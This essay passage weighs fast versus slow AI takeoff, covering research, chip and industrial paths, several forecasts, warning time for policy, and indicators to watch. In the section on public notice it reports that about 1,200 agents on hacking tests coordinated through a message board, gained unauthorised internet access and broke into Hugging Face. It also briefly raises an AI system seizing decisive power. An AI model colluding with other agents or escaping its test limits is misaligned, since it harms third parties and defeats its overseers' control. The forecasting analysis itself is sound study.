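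The reply gives fast takeoff a 40 to 50 percent chance, up from 30 percent when Christiano first wrote about the test, but nearly all of that probability is for cases near the boundary between fast and slow. It predicts that people and AI will make each other more productive, which would raise output while AI still did only a small part of the work. Another commenter thinks this effect is small enough to ignore, but says he would expect a slow takeoff if he changed his mind about it. The reply also suggests that a slow doubling of output will probably come before a fast one if AI's annual revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars before AI transforms the economy. If revenue reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, as it has so far, the result is much harder to predict.

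A takeoff can also be fast in capabilities but slow in output. Suppose AI takes over all AI research in 2028 and can do every cognitive task two years later, but employers take more than a decade to adopt it and robots improve slowly. Annual growth in world output rises to 10 percent in the mid-2030s and 20 percent by 2040, then stays there. This takeoff takes at most two years by Davidson's measure and could produce many years' worth of AI progress in one year, but it is slow by Christiano's test.

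### Three paths

Davidson and colleagues divide the ways AI can speed up its own progress into software research, chip research and chip production. They expect AI to take over software research first. Chip research should take longer because its experiments are physical and much of the knowledge passes informally from experienced researchers to newer ones. Chip production would come last because it requires capable robots as well as AI.

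*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion in AI capabilities from an "industrial explosion", in which automated industry expands itself. Chip production belongs mostly to the industrial side. A fully automated chip supply chain would need mines, power stations and construction, so it would be hard to build without automating much of the wider economy. Epoch AI similarly argues that once AI research runs short of chips, AI can relieve the shortage only if it is widely used in the semiconductor supply chain and probably beyond it.

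| Path | Limiting input | Plausible time scale | First visible sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software research on fixed chips | Computing power for experiments, and time to train new models | Months to a few years | The same chips produce much better models |
| Software and chip research together | Output of existing chip factories | A few years | New chips improve faster than in the past |
| Broad automation with reinvestment | Factories, robots and electricity | Years at first, with later doublings perhaps taking months | Construction, job losses in many industries and faster growth in output |

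The time scales are rough because AI could shorten the delays that set them. Training runs are the main delay on the software path. Ord calls the time for one round of improvement the generation time. If it is three months, packing ten years of progress into one would require each of that year's four new models to have about 300 times the effective compute of the last. Companies can improve an existing model much faster with further training and better tools, but Davidson and colleagues cite estimates that selected improvements of this kind help only as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in computing power.

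On the second path, better designs take time to replace old chips. Davidson and colleagues estimate that factories need about a year to make as many AI chips as already exist. If AI designs a chip twice as good as today's, total computing power will triple over that year instead of doubling. That is only 50 percent more than with today's design, although the benefit grows as factories make more of the new chips.

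The third path can also become very fast, but it starts slowly. With the saving and wear rates in the earlier machine example, each machine would have to pay for itself in about nine months for output to double in four years, and in three months for output to double in one year. Davidson and colleagues note that a population of fruit flies, including their brains, can double in about a day, which shows that very fast physical growth is possible. They accept that a general-purpose computer chip may be much harder to make than a fly's brain. The comparison also doesn't help predict how soon machines could approach such speeds.

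Davidson and colleagues give software alone a 50 percent chance of producing accelerating progress. They raise this to 75 percent if AI also does chip research, and to 90 percent if it does the work of producing chips too. These are very rough figures that ignore regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. In their companion note, they estimate the returns to chip research by starting with 5 for all inputs and lowering it to 3, because they assume that human thinking makes up 60 percent of those inputs. They then double it because better chips also allow more capable AI, and reduce it to about 4 because easy improvements are running out. That is far above the threshold of one, yet they give the chip research loop alone only a 65 percent chance of accelerating, so they evidently don't place much trust in the estimate.

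How far each path can go also affects how the takeoff feels to people living through it. Davidson and colleagues think software could improve about a trillionfold before reaching physical limits, which is 12 years of progress at the recent pace of effective compute. Better chips could add another six years' worth, and more chips about five, without using energy captured in space. They describe three scenarios:

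- In a gradual takeoff, software and chip research aren't enough for progress to keep accelerating. AI starts by improving about as fast as it did in 2020–2024, then speeds up as machines build more chip factories.
- In a bumpy takeoff, software improves about a thousandfold very quickly and then slows down. Further acceleration has to wait for better or more plentiful chips.
- In a rapid takeoff, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to make and install chips much faster.

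In the bumpy scenario, both sides of the dispute would be partly right. Research would start the takeoff, but the largest gains would come later and depend on industrial growth.

### What the forecasts assume

Davidson's 2023 forecast includes both channels. In his model, AI speeds up software and chip research, and it also raises output, which helps pay for larger training runs. His best guess was that training AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do 20 percent of them, though he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

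| Calculation | Years from 20 to 100 percent of tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Simple calculation, with no help from AI | 8 |
| Full model, with no help from AI | 12 |
| Full model, with AI doing a growing share of the work | 5 |
| Median of simulations that vary the assumptions | 3 |

AI's help reduces the best-guess takeoff from 12 years to 5. The median across simulations is shorter, partly because in some of them AI takes over research on software and chips much more easily than other work. The simulations give a 10 percent chance of a takeoff shorter than ten months and a 10 percent chance of one longer than 12 years.

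The order of automation affects this measure. If AI takes over AI research first, it may already do most of that research by the time it can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks in the wider economy. The measured period then starts when progress is already fast, so the takeoff looks short. When Davidson measured takeoff by research tasks alone, the median was 4.3 years. His model also leaves out delays in deploying new systems, so even if capabilities took off in three years, output could take much longer to change.

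Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) forecast the software path alone in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They report that, according to tentative extrapolations from METR's time horizons, by mid-2028 AI would be completing AI research projects that take people months. They calculate that if AI later does all AI research, software progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

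They begin with estimates by Ho and Whitfill of the returns to research in three areas of AI. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but for two of the three areas the 90 percent range extends below one, where progress would fade. They then average the exponents in the growth equation used earlier, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of software quality therefore takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, their estimate of the current pace.

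The λ of 1.40 deserves more scrutiny than the paper gives it. A value above one means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery, whereas economists usually assume one or less. The next table repeats the calculation with other values. One row uses the central estimate of 1.2 for r from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). That row combines their estimate with Chan and colleagues' starting pace and a λ of one, so it isn't their own forecast of takeoff speed.

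| Returns to software research (r) | λ | Time until software progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in software by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.39 (Chan and colleagues) | 1.40 | 17 months | about 400-fold |
| 1.39 | 1 | 23 months | about 4,000-fold |
| 1.39 | 0.5 | 44 months | about 15-million-fold |
| 1.2 (Davidson and Houlden) | 1 | 37 months | about a millionfold |

Under more cautious assumptions, the acceleration takes two to four years and happens only if the returns (r) stay above one while software improves by a factor of thousands or millions. If r is below one, as it is in the lower part of Davidson and Houlden's range, software progress never reaches ten times its starting speed.

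The equation also leaves out the bottlenecks discussed earlier. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the ninth doubling takes about 16 days, much shorter than a three-month training run. Quick improvements to existing models might fill part of that gap, but Chan and colleagues say they have no direct evidence of how much long training runs would slow progress.

The forecast is too slow because it assumes that the first doubling takes as long as it does today, even though AI would have greatly enlarged the research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could support the equivalent of about 20 million top researchers (range 2 million to 200 million). They divided the roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) that the company could generate each day by the 500,000 that AI used on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. The estimate assumes that all the chips OpenAI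 uses to run models would be used for research, leaving none to serve customers.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI researchers would compete with experiments for chips. It concludes that a company short of computing power should run no AI researchers at all if their ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers. This goes too far, because AI can also write code, analyse results and find mistakes that would waste an experiment. OpenAI's use of coding agents in research has since grown enormously, so the company evidently finds them worth the chips. Still, because AI researchers and experiments need the same chips, one company is unlikely to run 20 million full-time AI researchers without far more of this hardware.

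Inference Magazine predicts that deploying AI will add 3 to 9 percentage points to annual economic growth in the near future, probably near the lower end. It bases this range on a model of how many tasks AI can do, how cheaply it can do them and how well they replace other tasks. Added to ordinary growth of about 3 percent, this would double world output every 6 to 12 years. That would be historic, but slower than the four-year doubling in Christiano's test.

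These forecasts therefore differ partly because some describe research and others describe wider deployment. A tenfold acceleration in software research and 6 percent growth in output could happen in the same year.

### Would ordinary people notice first?

In an Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett predict that takeoff will be "diffuse and salient". "Diffuse" means that AI will take over work throughout the economy, with research making up only a small part. "Salient" means that most people will notice, for instance because many workers lose their jobs. They expect several waves of disruption before AI causes explosive economic growth or greatly speeds up medicine and technology.

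Erdil and Barnett's argument depends on money as well as capabilities. They expect chips to drive most progress, and AI companies need revenue to buy them. These companies earn more from ordinary work than from research. If software gains soon run into a shortage of chips, companies will have to fund better AI with revenue from customers. This is a good reason to expect wide deployment before the most extreme growth, particularly if that growth requires new factories.

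The split is a weaker reason to expect disruption before any acceleration in AI research, since AI progress could speed up while people still do some of the research. So far, AI has been used much more in AI research than in most other work, and most firms in the international survey of executives reported no effect on employment.

Automation can also spread widely without causing much public alarm. A company might stop replacing people who retire, or give the same staff more work to supervise. Mass layoffs in a single profession could dominate the news while most industries changed little. Events unrelated to jobs may also draw public attention. In July 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents tests of their hacking ability that they were supposed to complete separately. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access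 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident made AI's dangers more visible without displacing workers across the economy.

### A takeoff inside AI companies

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues against using economic growth to measure AI timelines or takeoff speed. He thinks the point of no return, after which people can no longer steer the outcome, will probably come before world output accelerates. It could come, for example, when an AI system or a small group gains decisive power. A measure based on output would then date the takeoff after that point, when it was too late to change the outcome.

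If one company had AI equal to 20 million researchers, it would add about 0.6 percent to the world's workforce of roughly 3.5 billion. With a labour elasticity of 0.6, this would raise output by only about 0.3 percent. Even if each AI researcher were worth ten average workers, the gain would be about 3 percent. But the leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers, so the same AI workforce could increase their research labour thousands of times over.

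The reply apparently by Christiano also argues that AI labour can move between jobs more easily than people can, so a large share of it may go into AI research even though only a tiny share of people work there. If half of all AI labour went into improving AI, progress could speed up noticeably when AI's output equalled that of millions of people, long before it equalled that of billions.

National accounts would miss much of this, because they generally value a company's in-house research at what it costs. If an AI company spends $50 billion on research this year and another $50 billion next year, measured research investment stays the same even if the second year's work achieves ten times as much.

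Large differences in AI's ability can also produce only small differences in economic output. Given the bottlenecks described earlier, output would be similar whether AI had become fifty or a thousand times better at half the economy's tasks. That difference in ability could still matter a great deal for cyberattacks or weapons design.

Christiano's test could count unfinished research at its eventual value. The reply describes hypothetical outside accountants who estimate the present value of everything on Earth. It calls fast takeoff fairly unlikely by that standard, because much of the AI research would count as output before it reached customers. But no statistics agency can make this estimate reliably, and market valuations would be a poor substitute if investors misunderstood the technology.

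A takeoff inside a company would probably not stay secret for long. Rivals would see better models, employees would talk, and the company would want revenue or investment to pay for more chips. It might stay secret for months rather than years, but on the software path a few months could be a large part of the takeoff.

### Warning time and policy

Chan and colleagues' equation implies that there would be little warning before software progress became very fast. If progress became ten times as fast as today after 17 months, it would be only about 1.5 times as fast after six months and 2.7 times after a year. The first year would bring about 1.4 years' worth of software progress at today's pace, and the next five months would bring another 1.8 years' worth. A regulator who waited for unmistakable evidence would have only a few months to act before progress was ten times as fast.

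The paper therefore calls for governments to prepare in advance. It proposes requirements for companies to report on automated research, independent evaluations before AI systems are used internally, limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, and ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. It acknowledges that governments could abuse these powers, for instance by slowing every company except one they favoured.

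If Erdil and Barnett are right, governments will have longer to respond and the public will push them to act. They expect AI to take over jobs gradually, over several years or even decades, and public opinion to change profoundly before the most transformative effects arrive. Governments would need to address unemployment insurance, taxes and retraining early. Policymakers could learn from each wave of automation before the next, but public pressure might lead them to protect particular jobs while neglecting research inside AI companies.

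The path also affects who can slow a takeoff down. Davidson and colleagues expect that a software takeoff would most likely begin in the US, where most AI chips and leading developers are, and could concentrate power in one company. A takeoff that needed better chips would give Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands influence through the chip supply chain. If it needed a much larger industrial base, China and the Gulf states could become more important, since they can build quickly. More countries would then have some control over its pace, though governments would find it harder to agree on limits.

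Some preparations make sense whichever view is right. Requiring AI companies to report how they use AI in research is a small burden compared with the harm a missed acceleration could cause. Governments can also plan support for displaced workers now and hold most of the money until employment starts to fall. But a strict cap on research is harder to justify if a lack of chips will soon slow progress anyway.

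### Indicators to watch

Many of the most visible signs fit both views. Companies would build more data centres whether they wanted to run experiments or serve customers. Employment among programmers could also fall under either view, because the same coding agents can automate work at software firms and in AI research. The following signs would be more informative.

| Indicator | If AI research accelerates first | If broad automation comes first |
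| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power needed to train a model of a given ability | Falls faster each year, even if a company gets few new chips | Falls at about the recent rate |
| Research computing power used to run AI researchers | Rises to a large share, and research speeds up with it | Matters less than computing power used to serve customers |
| Jobs and pay outside software | Change little at first | Change across many industries |
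| Economic growth | Stays near its old rate until AI spreads | Rises well above it before AI research speeds up much |
| Robots and automated factories | Expand later | Expand early |

Software efficiency is probably the best early indicator of a takeoff in research, but outsiders would have trouble measuring it. Chan and colleagues' doubling time of 4.5 months implies about 2.7 doublings a year, while Davidson and colleagues' threefold yearly improvement implies 1.6. These estimates of the current pace differ by more than the expected acceleration in the first six months. Companies could reduce this problem by regularly testing how much computing power they need to reproduce the same older model with their newest methods.

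Better measurements of research spending would help too. Chan and colleagues, like Cunningham and colleagues, ask companies to report how they divide that spending. A rising share for AI researchers would be much stronger evidence of acceleration if software also improved faster without a matching increase in experiments. If the share rose but software efficiency stayed on its old trend, chips or human decisions would probably be holding the AI researchers back.

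Surveys of employers could test the other view. AI's effects would count as diffuse only if it reduced hiring or changed pay in industries as different as insurance, retail and transport. Erdil and Barnett's prediction would become much less plausible if software progress stayed at three times its old pace for a year while work outside the technology industry barely changed. Widespread disruption of occupations by AI, with progress in algorithms still near its present rate, would make the prediction much stronger.
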